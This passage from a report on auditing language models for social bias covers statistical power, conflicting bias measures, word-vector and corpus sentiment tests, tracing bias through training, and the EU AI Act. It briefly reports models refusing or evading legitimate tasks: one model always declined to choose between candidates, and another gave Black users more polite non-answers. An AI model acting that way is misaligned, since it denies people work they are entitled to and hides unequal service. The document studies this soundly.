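The 1,500 pairs provide only as much information as about 250 independent pairs, so the true margin of error is √5.9, or 2.4, times as large as the one calculated by treating every pair as independent. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, cites research in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

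An easy solution is to average the gap within each prompt and then analyse the 30 averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with about 2 billion data points, averaging the scores for each named person or organisation before running any significance tests. Without this step, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

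Guidetti and Ryan had a related problem. They used the same 14 requests in every condition but treated all 378 answers as independent, which could have hidden a real gap. A request about a wedding probably gets a more cheerful answer than one about a scientist, whatever the group, and their test counted such differences as noise. Comparing the versions of each request with one another would have removed that noise. This change could raise or lower their p-value, and they recommend redoing the analysis.

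### How many prompts a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For matched prompts with one answer per version, the standard formula is roughly

prompts needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / true gap)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% threshold and the 80% power. The standard deviation measures how much the difference between two groups' scores varies from prompt to prompt. The figures from Amiri-Margavi and colleagues imply that it is about 0.4 for the GPT-4 comparisons and 0.5 for the Llama comparisons. The table uses 0.5 and rounds the results.

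| True gap in sentiment | Size by convention | Prompts for one planned comparison | Prompts for 28 comparisons with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Medium | 30 | 60 |
| 0.10 | Small | 200 | 400 |
| 0.05 | Very small | 800 | 1,600 |

The career audit's 30 prompts were enough to detect a medium gap in one comparison, as the researchers note. Detecting a gap of 0.12, like the one in the invented company's appraisals, would take about 140 prompts.

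With 30 prompts, a true gap of 0.10 would be significant only about 19% of the time. When it was, the measured gap would be too large, because only gaps of about 0.18 or more reach significance with that sample size. Small studies therefore tend to exaggerate the gaps they find, and a larger repeat of the same study will probably find a smaller gap.

Generating several answers per prompt also helps, but only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not real differences between prompts. Suppose randomness accounts for 80% of the variance in the differences between the two versions of each prompt. With ten answers to each version, the company would need about 55 prompts instead of 200 to detect a gap of 0.10, but it would have to generate about 1,100 answers instead of 400. More answers per prompt therefore make sense mainly when good prompts are harder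 to get than answers.

Researchers can also check a test's statistical power by adding artificial shifts of known size to data with no real difference and counting how often the test detects them. Kumar (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation*, which tested whether ten small open models prefer stereotyped sentences less strongly in seven other languages than in English, using a score from 0 to 1. With about 360 test items, the method detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items.

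Kumar also measured how much rewording alone changed the scores on the English items. The average moved by about 0.008, which is close to the drop of 0.007 for Spanish but much smaller than the drop of 0.030 for Hindi. Single items were much less stable, with the models preferring the same sentence after rewording only about 70% of the time. An organisation can make a similar check by writing two versions of every prompt and comparing the scores for the same group. If the scores for Maria's appraisals differ as much between the two wordings as they differ from Mark's within one wording, the gap between Maria and Mark is not yet evidence of bias.

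### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no gap, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. GPT-4's gap of 0.12 between older and younger US-born men had a 95% confidence interval from -0.03 to +0.28. The true gap could plausibly be zero, but it could also be more than twice the gap in the invented company, so the result does not show that GPT-4 treats these users equally.

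To show that treatment is similar, researchers first have to choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant. If the company chooses 0.05, it can conclude that the chatbot treats men and women similarly only when the whole confidence interval lies between -0.05 and +0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes nearly 400 prompts even if the measured gap is zero.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a more informative null result. None of its 36 planned comparisons of language models' decisions between groups remained significant after correction. One gap in callback rates was -0.2 percentage points, with an interval from -0.5 to +0.2. If a difference of half a percentage point is too small to matter, this is evidence of similar treatment in that task.

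### Measures that disagree about which model is fairer

Even a precise result may not hold under another measure of bias. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models with three methods: multiple-choice questions, a language model as judge, and Huang and colleagues' measure of the distance between sentiment scores. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL ranked fairest with the judge but least fair on sentiment. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on the multiple-choice questions, second with the judge and third on sentiment.

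Chance could explain part of this. The sentiment method used only about ten prompts for each of 31 nationalities and scored a model by the largest distance between any two nationalities. With 465 pairs to compare, the largest distance will often come from an unusual batch of answers.

Different measures can rank models differently even when the prompts are the same. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) had three small models complete BOLD prompts about Black and white people. VaultGemma 1B had the smallest racial gap in regard, Gemma 3 1B in sentiment and Gemma 2 2B in toxicity. The models often differed by only a percentage point or two, so a company choosing between them should not put much weight on any of the three rankings.

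*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compares two kinds of test built from the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. One checks whether a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the other checks whether it infers the stereotype from a person's identity. Scores on one test explained at most 33% of the variation in scores on the other.

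In the broadest comparison, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published or new tests of gender bias at work and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Two of the tests were nearly useless because the models almost always gave neutral answers. The researchers measured how closely the other eight tests' rankings of the models by bias matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.07, no better than chance.

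Even the direction of the bias depended on the test. The models followed male stereotypes about occupations in open-ended descriptions of people, but usually favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates. In a similar test of social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. The sentiment version of BOLD measured an average bias close to zero and did not rank the models consistently from one half of its prompts to the other.

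Guey and colleagues present convincing evidence of bias in five of their ten tests, where the bias had a clear and consistent direction. They conclude that eight tests detected bias, which is too generous because they averaged the size of each model's bias without its direction. That average is above zero even if every model's result is pure noise. The tests were also short, with 12 to 40 items each. The researchers estimate that reliably ranking such similar models would take about 250 items instead of 40 for the test based on free descriptions, and about 1,000 instead of 32 for another.

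### Naming groups one at a time or side by side

The invented company could ask its chatbot to appraise Maria and Mark separately, or ask which of them to promote. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* that whether a test detects any bias can depend on this choice. They rewrote existing tests so that each question appeared in both forms, such as "Should the school hire Mary?" and "Who should be hired?" with Mary and James as the options. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first one and generated 25 answers to each prompt.

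In one test about who should get an opportunity, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap when it judged each person separately. When it had to choose between a man and a woman, it chose the woman about 88% of the time. Other models had much smaller gaps in that test. Across five tests of gender bias, though, gaps were nearly always larger in direct comparisons than in separate judgments, but only when the question gave too little information to determine the answer.

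A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference. If a model rates two candidates almost equally but always chooses the higher-rated one, the results will show the largest possible gap. Direct comparison is therefore good for detecting a preference but poor for estimating how much it would affect separate appraisals.

Other details of the question also changed the results. Without an instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman only about 62% of the time. When it was allowed not to answer, it declined in 92% of cases, but its remaining choices were still uneven. Guey and colleagues had to leave Claude Sonnet 4 out of their hiring test because it always refused to choose. Counting refusals as fair answers would give a model a better score for avoiding the question, so researchers should report them separately.

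### What a credible test should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether a gap would appear again:

- The model and settings: the exact version, the dates, the temperature, the length limit and any standing instructions. Guidetti and Ryan could not recover the dates or exact versions for their test, so nobody can repeat it exactly.
- The prompts: their full wording, the number of answers to each, and whether they named groups separately or side by side. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends also disclosing prompts that the researchers tried and abandoned.
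- The scorer: its name, its cut-offs and its error rates for each group on a sample of the answers.
- The gap: each group's average, the difference between them and a confidence interval that treats prompts, not answers, as the independent units.
- The comparisons: how many the researchers made, which they planned in advance and how they corrected for the number.
- The power: the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, especially if it found none.
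- A second opinion: the same comparison with another scorer and another set of prompts. Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table with a row for each set of prompts and temperature and a column for each scorer, plus human ratings of some of the texts.

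## Tracing a model's bias to the text it was trained on

A reliable test of a finished model can show that it writes differently about two groups, but not where it learned to do so. Suppose the invented company's chatbot writes less positive appraisals of women than of men. It may have learned this from the web pages in its original training text, from old appraisals the company used to fine-tune it, or from the ratings people gave its answers during training. The company's standing instructions to the chatbot could also be responsible, and they are much easier to change than the model.

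Researchers look for the source of a model's bias by measuring which words the model associates with each group, scoring the training text, and checking whether the two patterns match. A match makes the training text a likely source. To show that the text caused the bias, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model.

### Associations in word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the words are largely unrelated.

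The best-known test for bias in these vectors is the word-embedding association test ("word embedding" is another name for a word vector). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on a psychological test of whether people sort words faster when, for instance, they press the same key for flowers and pleasant words than when they press the same key for insects and pleasant words.

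The test needs two lists of words to compare, such as men's and women's names, and two lists of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It calculates an association for each name:

association = average cosine with the pleasant words - average cosine with the unpleasant words

The effect size then compares the two lists of names:

*d* = (average association of list X - average association of list Y) / standard deviation of the associations of all the names

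Suppose the company trains word vectors on its old appraisals and gets these results:

| Name | Cosine with pleasant words | Cosine with unpleasant words | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| James | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Anna | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Maria | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The men's names average 0.18 and the women's 0.08. The standard deviation of all four associations is 0.054, so *d* is 0.10 / 0.054, or about 1.9. That is close to the maximum of 2 because the names separate cleanly into two groups, but *d* doesn't measure how large the associations are. It would still be 1.9 if every association were a tenth as large.

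To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the test reshuffles the names between the two lists and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. There are only six ways to split four names into two pairs, so the company would need longer lists to get a p-value below 1/6.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors that another team had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The table shows some of their results.

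| Association | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant words | 1.21 |
| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 1.81 |
| Science with male terms, the arts with female terms | 1.24 |

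The vectors also contained accurate information about society. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's link to women in the vectors had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its workers in the United States who were women. The test can't distinguish a prejudice from a fact that the text reports correctly.

It also provides weaker evidence about current language models than about the text the vectors were trained on. "Maria" has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a modern model represents a word differently depending on its context. Word vectors are still a way to summarise the associations in a large collection of documents with little computation.

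### Running a sentiment classifier on identity terms

The association test compares only two groups at a time, and its effect size is hard to relate to anything a program might do. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, propose a measure called Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, which covers any number of groups:

1. Take a published list of positive and negative words, and look up the vector for each.
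2. Train a simple classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word is negative.
3. Run the classifier on the vectors of identity terms, such as "Mexican" and "Scottish", which should be neutral.
4. Divide each term's probability of being negative by the total for all the terms, so that the results add up to 1.
5. Measure how far these shares are from being equal.

If there are *t* terms and their shares are *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the last step is

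bias = sum over all the terms of *p* × ln(*t* × *p*)

The bias is zero when all the shares are equal. If four nationalities have probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, the shares are one sixth for each of the first three and one half for the last, and the bias is 0.14.

Sweeney and Najafian compared three widely used sets of word vectors.

| Identity terms | GloVe | Word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
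| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

ConceptNet's vectors were the least biased, possibly because they come partly from curated sources. The researchers describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than that of the other two, although for religion it is only about 3.5 times lower than Word2vec's.

The measure can mislead because it is relative. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 also give a bias of 0.14, even though the classifier would hardly ever label any of these terms negative. If the classifier gave every nationality a 90% probability of being negative, the bias would be zero. Anyone using the measure should look at the original probabilities too.

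The method also shows one way scorers become biased. The classifier is trained only on ordinary positive and negative words, so its training data has no label for "Mexican". If it scores the word as negative, that is because the vector for "Mexican" resembles those of negative words. A scorer can therefore be biased even when every training example is labeled correctly.

### Sentiment near identity terms

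Word vectors are an indirect summary of a text. If the training text itself is public, researchers can score the sentiment of the passages that mention each group.

*The Pile* does this for religion and gender as well as race, by averaging the sentiment of words that appear in the same sentences as each term. From highest to lowest average, the religious terms were "Buddhist", "Hindu", "Christian", "atheist", "Muslim" and "Jew". The low score for "Jew" may reflect the word's history as an insult.

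The averages for "he" and "she" did not differ significantly, but the words that appeared with them did. "Military" and "criminal" appeared disproportionately with "he", and "little", "married" and "happy" with "she". Such differences can cancel out in an average. Co-occurrence is also weak evidence of who a word describes. For example, "religious" often appeared with "atheist", presumably because people discuss atheism in conversations about religion.

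In *What's in My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues made a similar comparison across nine collections of text, including the Pile. They scored whole sentences and found that, for most religious, racial and gender terms, the sentences containing the term were neutral or slightly positive on average. The Pile's developers had found slightly negative averages for most terms, probably because they scored only the words that appeared most often near each term.

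The exception was "black". Sentences containing phrases such as "black man" had lower scores than the others in every collection. Part of this difference may come from the scorer rather than the text. Elazar and colleagues used a version of TextBlob, which gave a negative score even to a neutral sentence about a Black neighbour in Venkit and Wilson's test. A scorer with this fault would lower the scores of sentences containing "black" in any collection, regardless of their meaning.

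TextBlob probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since "black" also scored lowest among racial terms in the Pile's own analysis, which used a different word list. Replacing each racial term with a placeholder before scoring would show how much of the gap remains.

The nine collections also overlap. About half of the unique documents in RedPajama come from C4. Many documents also appear more than once within a collection. Whether to count the copies depends on the question. A study of what people write should count a copied news story once, but a model may learn more from a story it trains on 100 times than from one it sees once.

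### Why "white" had the most negative regard

The IBM method of Udagawa and colleagues removes false matches, such as "blind date", before it scores regard. A small classifier takes the sentence and a short definition, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity", and predicts whether the term has that meaning. It agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.59) with the larger language model that labelled its training examples. On a few terms that people also labelled, agreement was similar (0.56 to 0.70), both among people and between people and the models.

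The researchers then ran their regard classifier, which was trained on a language model's labels, on up to 100,000 Common Crawl sentences per term. Among racial terms, "white" had the highest share of negative sentences, at more than 20%.

Many of those sentences were evidently about racist violence, which may explain the result. They included the words "supremacist", "racists", "mob" and "murdered". This fits the explanation for Gopher's low scores for "White", that writers seldom call someone white unless race is already the subject. The result therefore means that when writers call someone white, they are unusually likely to be describing someone who did something bad, not that the web is more hostile to white people than to other groups.

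The three analyses don't even agree on which racial term has the lowest score:

| Analysis | What it scored | Lowest racial term |
|---|---|---|
| *The Pile* | Sentiment of nearby words | "black" |
| Elazar and colleagues | Sentiment of whole sentences | "black" |
| Udagawa and colleagues | Regard for the people mentioned | "white" |

A report of a police shooting lowers the sentiment score of "black", but it shouldn't lower regard for the victim. The IBM classifier may sometimes treat a report of a terrible event as a bad opinion of the person it happened to. The most typical words in the sentences about Black people that it rated negative included "shot", "fatally", "misconduct" and "falsely", which could easily come from reports about victims of the police.

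The researchers found these typical words with a score that combines frequency and regard:

score = the smaller of (frequency ratio, regard ratio)

The frequency ratio is how often a word appears in sentences with one racial term, divided by its average across all racial terms. The regard ratio is the share of those sentences with a given regard label, divided by one third because there are three possible labels. Suppose "racist" appears four times as often with "white" as with the average racial term, and 60% of those sentences show negative regard. The frequency ratio is 4 and the regard ratio is 0.6 / 0.333 = 1.8, so the score for negative regard is 1.8.

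Frequency alone mostly produced obvious words for "Arab", such as "Palestinian" and "Israeli". The combined score produced words much closer to what people usually mean by stereotypes, including "terrorist" and "bomb" for negative regard and "generosity" and "hospitality" for positive regard.

Udagawa and colleagues also removed sentences until no more than 1% of those about each group showed negative regard. "Supremacist" then appeared with "white" only 19% as often as before, and "terrorist" with "Arab" 46% as often. They didn't train a model on the reduced text, so it is unknown whether its output would have been fairer. Such a model might also have been worse at answering questions about white supremacist violence, because less of its training text would have covered the subject.

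### How well models find biased text

Regard classifiers and word lists produce averages, but a developer who wants to remove biased passages from training text also needs a program that can identify individual passages. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this task with 46,781 English texts from 12 existing datasets. The models had to determine whether a text was biased against people and, if so, on which of nine grounds, such as race, religion or disability.

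The table shows results for four of the models. The prompted ones had ten relevant examples in their instructions.

| Model | Biased texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, prompted | 35.9% | 18.6% | 0.37 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 4.6% | 55.7% | 0.59 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, prompted | 7.5% | 55.2% | 0.63 seconds |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 22.5% | 0.10 seconds |

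Llama Guard, a model for moderating chatbots, recognised hateful language well but missed many stereotypes. The large general-purpose models caught nearly everything but also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The fine-tuned classifier had the best balance, although training on examples from the same 12 datasets as the test gave it an advantage.

Even the fine-tuned classifier would raise far too many false alarms on ordinary web pages. About 70% of the benchmark's texts were biased, and at that proportion roughly 90% of the texts the classifier flagged would really be biased. If only 2% of texts were biased, about 8% of the flagged texts would be, so a developer who deleted them all would mostly be deleting harmless writing.

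The share of biased texts it missed also differed by up to 21 percentage points between the nine grounds. The tested models generally had more trouble with bias about nationality and physical appearance. They also struggled with bias against people for two characteristics at once, such as their race and gender. The benchmark doesn't show whether the models detect hostility to Black people and hostility to Asian people equally well, because it counts both as race.

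All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current ones may well be more accurate. But cost limits which models developers can use. C4, a collection of web pages that Google built for training language models, contains 365 million documents. Checking them one after another would take more than a year at 0.10 seconds each, and nearly seven years at 0.59 seconds. Developers can split the work among many machines, but they have to pay for those machines.

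C4's creators used a much simpler filter, which deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this filter deleted 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of deleted pages mentioning "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. A filter meant to make training text less hostile can therefore remove much of what a group writes, as well as harmless writing about that group.

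### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

For some developers, checking training data for bias will soon be a legal duty in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems that developers build by training on data. It requires them to:

- examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
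- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data that could prevent them from complying with the law
- use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
- take into account the people and places for which they intend the system.

The article doesn't mention sentiment scores or specify how large a gap is acceptable. Comparing regard across groups could be part of the examination but wouldn't be enough by itself, since a recruitment system can discriminate even if its training data contains no unfriendly text.

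These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and policing, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The high-risk list includes systems for evaluating workers' performance, so the invented company's appraisal tool could fall under Article 10. A general-purpose chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for appraisals. The chatbot's developer has other duties, including documenting the training data and, where applicable, the methods used to detect bias in it.

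### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

Finding a bias in training text doesn't show that a model learned it. Dodge and colleagues looked for a connection by measuring the same bias in C4 and in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4.

UnifiedQA answered 294,000 questions that each named two of 15 ethnic groups. One mentioned an Arab woman and a Jewish woman in the same class and asked which drove badly. The questions contained no information about the answer, and each had a counterpart asking about something good. UnifiedQA's answers favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time, more than any other group. They favoured "Arab" only 37.0% of the time and "African" slightly less often.

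The researchers then collected every paragraph in C4 containing "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words. They used a word list based on how people write in many Reddit communities. The next table shows the share of these sentiment words that were positive.

| Text | Near "Jewish" | Near "Arab" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 points |
| New York Times pages | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 points |
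| Al Jazeera pages | 42.5% | 42.8% | -0.3 points |

C4 therefore leaned in the same direction as the model. The size of the lean is uncertain because it depends heavily on the word list. With VADER's list, the gap in C4 was only 2.0 points, and with a short list based on the test questions, it was 1.4. The Al Jazeera result is also imprecise because it comes from only about 1,600 sentiment words near "Jewish".

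A bigger problem is that the comparison has only two groups. If C4 had no influence on the model, C4 and the model would still favor the same group half the time. The researchers chose "Jewish" and "Arab" because they were among the most extreme groups in the model's answers and easy to search for. The evidence would be far more convincing if all 15 groups ranked in a similar order in C4 and in the model's answers.

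The search also counted paragraphs that weren't about people. "Jewish" may describe a museum or a recipe, and "Arab" appears in the name of the United Arab Emirates. IBM's method for removing false matches would help with this. The form of a word can also matter, which may be why "Jewish" scored well in C4 while "Jew" had the lowest score among religious terms in the Pile.

The model's gap of 30 points is much larger than the one in C4, but this doesn't necessarily mean training amplified the bias. UnifiedQA had to choose one of the two people in every question, and forced choices can exaggerate a slight preference. It was also trained further on question-answering datasets after T5's training on C4, and those could have contributed to the bias. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link.

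### Following bias through training

Researchers can't tell when a model acquired a bias by testing only the finished model. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, and researchers can test each one. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the largest study of this kind covered here, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints.

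They measured a preference for stereotypes, not sentiment. Each test item has two versions, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the share of items for which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A stereotype can also be flattering. In one item about a chess player, the player is Asian in the stereotyped version and Hispanic in the other. A model could therefore get a high bias score while writing about every group in an equally positive tone.

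In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score on one test rose from 46% before training to 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. Scores then changed little overall, even when the models were later trained to follow instructions.

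The changes in these scores are more informative than their levels. In theory, a model without bias scores 50%, but the untrained model scored 21% on items about religion. The two versions of each item must therefore differ in some way besides the stereotype that affects the score. After 20,000 training steps the score was 41%, which on its own suggests a slight preference against stereotypes but is about twice the untrained model's score.

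To connect this with the training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each item appeared within 40 words of each other. They used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂(how often two words appear together / how often they would by chance)

Suppose "Italy" appears with "lazy" twice as often as chance would predict, and with "diligent" half as often as chance would predict. The PMIs of the two pairs are 1 and -1, a difference of 2 in the direction of the stereotype. The researchers then checked whether models preferred the stereotype more often when this difference was larger, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency.

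The relationship was absent before training. From 2,000 steps onwards, it was consistently significant on two sets of test items and for two models trained on different collections of text, and it lasted through OLMo 2's later training. This is better evidence than the C4 case because it compares hundreds of items instead of two groups, and the relationship appears as the model learns from the text.

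This is still only a correlation between how often words appear together and how strongly the model links them. Both may have the same cause, without the counted passages being responsible for the model's bias. The researchers also report that the bias score rose with general language ability, with correlations of 0.80 or more. That adds little evidence, because almost any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated.

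### Does later training remove it?

The researchers also looked inside three small models before and after their later training. They disrupted each model's internal representation of the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, then restored parts of the original representation and measured how much of the preference returned. Parts taken from either version of a model worked about as well in the other version. Later training had apparently left the learned association largely in place.

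The strength of the preference rose a little in some cases and fell a little in others. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen 2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

The evidence from Yahia and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that reducing bias effectively requires changes during pre-training. They examined ordinary later training, not training designed to reduce these biases, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also measured the probability of prepared sentences, and a chatbot may keep an association internally but have learned not to express it in an appraisal.

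### Changing the mixture of training text

If a model's bias comes from its training text, changing the text should change the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Some were trained without a particular source, such as Reddit, others on different mixtures of two large collections, and others on text that had passed a stricter quality filter.

The effects were uneven. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. One quality filter raised the overall score by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Models trained on mixtures of the two large collections scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on one test, and their scores did not rise or fall steadily as the proportions changed.

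Chance may explain a good deal of this. Only one model was trained on each mixture, and training the same model twice gives different results because its starting numbers and the order of its documents are random. Ten smaller models, identical except for this randomness, had overall scores with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 points on the two tests. For items about physical appearance, their highest and lowest scores were 19 points apart.

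Leaving out any source raised the scores for physical appearance on one test and religion on the other. This result looks particularly suspicious, because it is hard to see why every source would reduce the same stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the baseline model, which was trained on all the sources, happened to score low on those items. There were only 72 items about appearance and 79 about religion.

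Results from the 25 models suggest that developers can't count on removing a whole website or applying a general quality filter to make a model fairer, but they don't show that training text has little influence.

### What would show causation

The clearest evidence that certain passages cause a bias would come from editing only those passages and retraining the model. Díaz and colleagues did something close to this when they left out about 1% of a sentiment classifier's training tweets, which removed nearly all of its age bias.

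*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a language model's behaviour to its training text. Researchers choose test items that reveal the behaviour, then find the training documents that match them, using co-occurrence counts or a search program. They edit those documents, retrain a saved checkpoint on the edited text, and repeat the test. The paper applies the method to gender bias and to how models learn facts.

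The invented company could run a similar experiment on the old appraisals it used for fine-tuning:

1. Make a copy of the appraisals and swap the gender in a randomly chosen half, changing names and pronouns but nothing else. On average, women and men now receive equally warm appraisals.
2. Make another copy with a harmless change of about the same size, such as swapping the names of two departments. This shows whether editing by itself affects the result.
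3. Fine-tune the original chatbot separately on each version, several times, with different random starting conditions.
4. Have every resulting chatbot write appraisals of Maria and Mark from the same prompts, and compare the gaps in sentiment.

Suppose the gap is 0.12 with the original appraisals, 0.12 with the department names swapped and 0.03 with the genders swapped. The old appraisals would then account for about 0.09 of the gap. The remaining 0.03 would probably come from earlier training or from the scorer, which the company could check by masking the names.

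Researchers need to repeat the training because scores vary randomly between models. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, as on one of the stereotype tests, they need about seven models for each version of the text to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 2 points. Training that many models is affordable when fine-tuning a small model, but not when training a leading one from scratch.

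Starting from a saved checkpoint reduces the compute the experiment needs, but it can hide an effect. If most of a bias forms in the first 7% of pre-training, as in OLMo 2, a late checkpoint may already contain it. Editing the remaining text might then change little, even if similar passages caused the bias earlier. Researchers who get a small effect from a late checkpoint should therefore repeat the experiment from an early one before concluding that the text was not responsible.

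## Biases that sentiment scores do not show

Suppose the invented company retrains its chatbot until its appraisals of women and men have the same average sentiment score. The chatbot could still praise Maria for kindness and Mark for judgement, give Maria vaguer career advice, or recommend only Mark for promotion.

### Flattering stereotypes

"Maria is a wonderful, caring colleague" and "Mark is a brilliant, decisive leader" are both high praise, but a company looking for a new head of department will probably choose Mark. As with the recommendation letters for chemists, a sentiment score could easily miss the difference. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) cites research on stories by GPT-3, which mostly described female characters by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

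A regard score might not help either, since both sentences give a good impression of the employee. Listing the words that appear disproportionately often with each group, as Megatron-Turing's developers did, is more likely to reveal the difference.

### Leaving a group out

Average sentiment scores for each group also do not show when a group is nearly absent from a model's writing. Finkley and colleagues had six language models continue a story in which a talking animal of unstated gender says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The researchers identified the animal's gender from the pronouns in 23,800 stories and compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued the river version.

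| Animal's gender | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| Female | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Neutral or no pronoun | 57.2% | 46.7% |

Models and people wrote about male animals equally often, but the models nearly always used "it" or no pronoun where some people would have written "she". More than half of the models' few female characters were cats.

A sentiment test comparing about 9,700 stories about male animals with about 520 about female ones might well score them as equally cheerful and miss the difference in numbers. The company could have the same problem if it asked its chatbot to invent examples of outstanding employees and almost none were women.

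Finkley and colleagues argue that models which avoid bias by staying neutral can erase women. The overall figures fit this argument, but the study doesn't show why the models avoided gender, and "it" is a normal English pronoun for a bear. Not every model was neutral, since GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories.

### Friendly answers that help less

Two users can get equally warm answers of different quality. Dobson (2026) reports in *When 'I think' costs you* that chatbots produce less polished workplace writing when the request uses wording more common among women. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typos.

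A model may also change a user's dialect without warning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that six models favored Standard American English when continuing texts that began in African American English. Someone who wanted help finishing a post in their own dialect could get a friendly reply that didn't sound like them.

*Dialect vs Demographics* shows how a measure of attitude can miss unhelpful answers. The researchers asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 of BOLD's Wikipedia openings. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singlish (informal Singaporean English) or standard English.

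Qwen always tried to answer, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white. Across all versions, only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were polite evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it.

The regard scores showed no sign of this. Answers to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers to users who said they were white. The regard comparison apparently excluded the failures, so it could not show that one group had received fewer answers.

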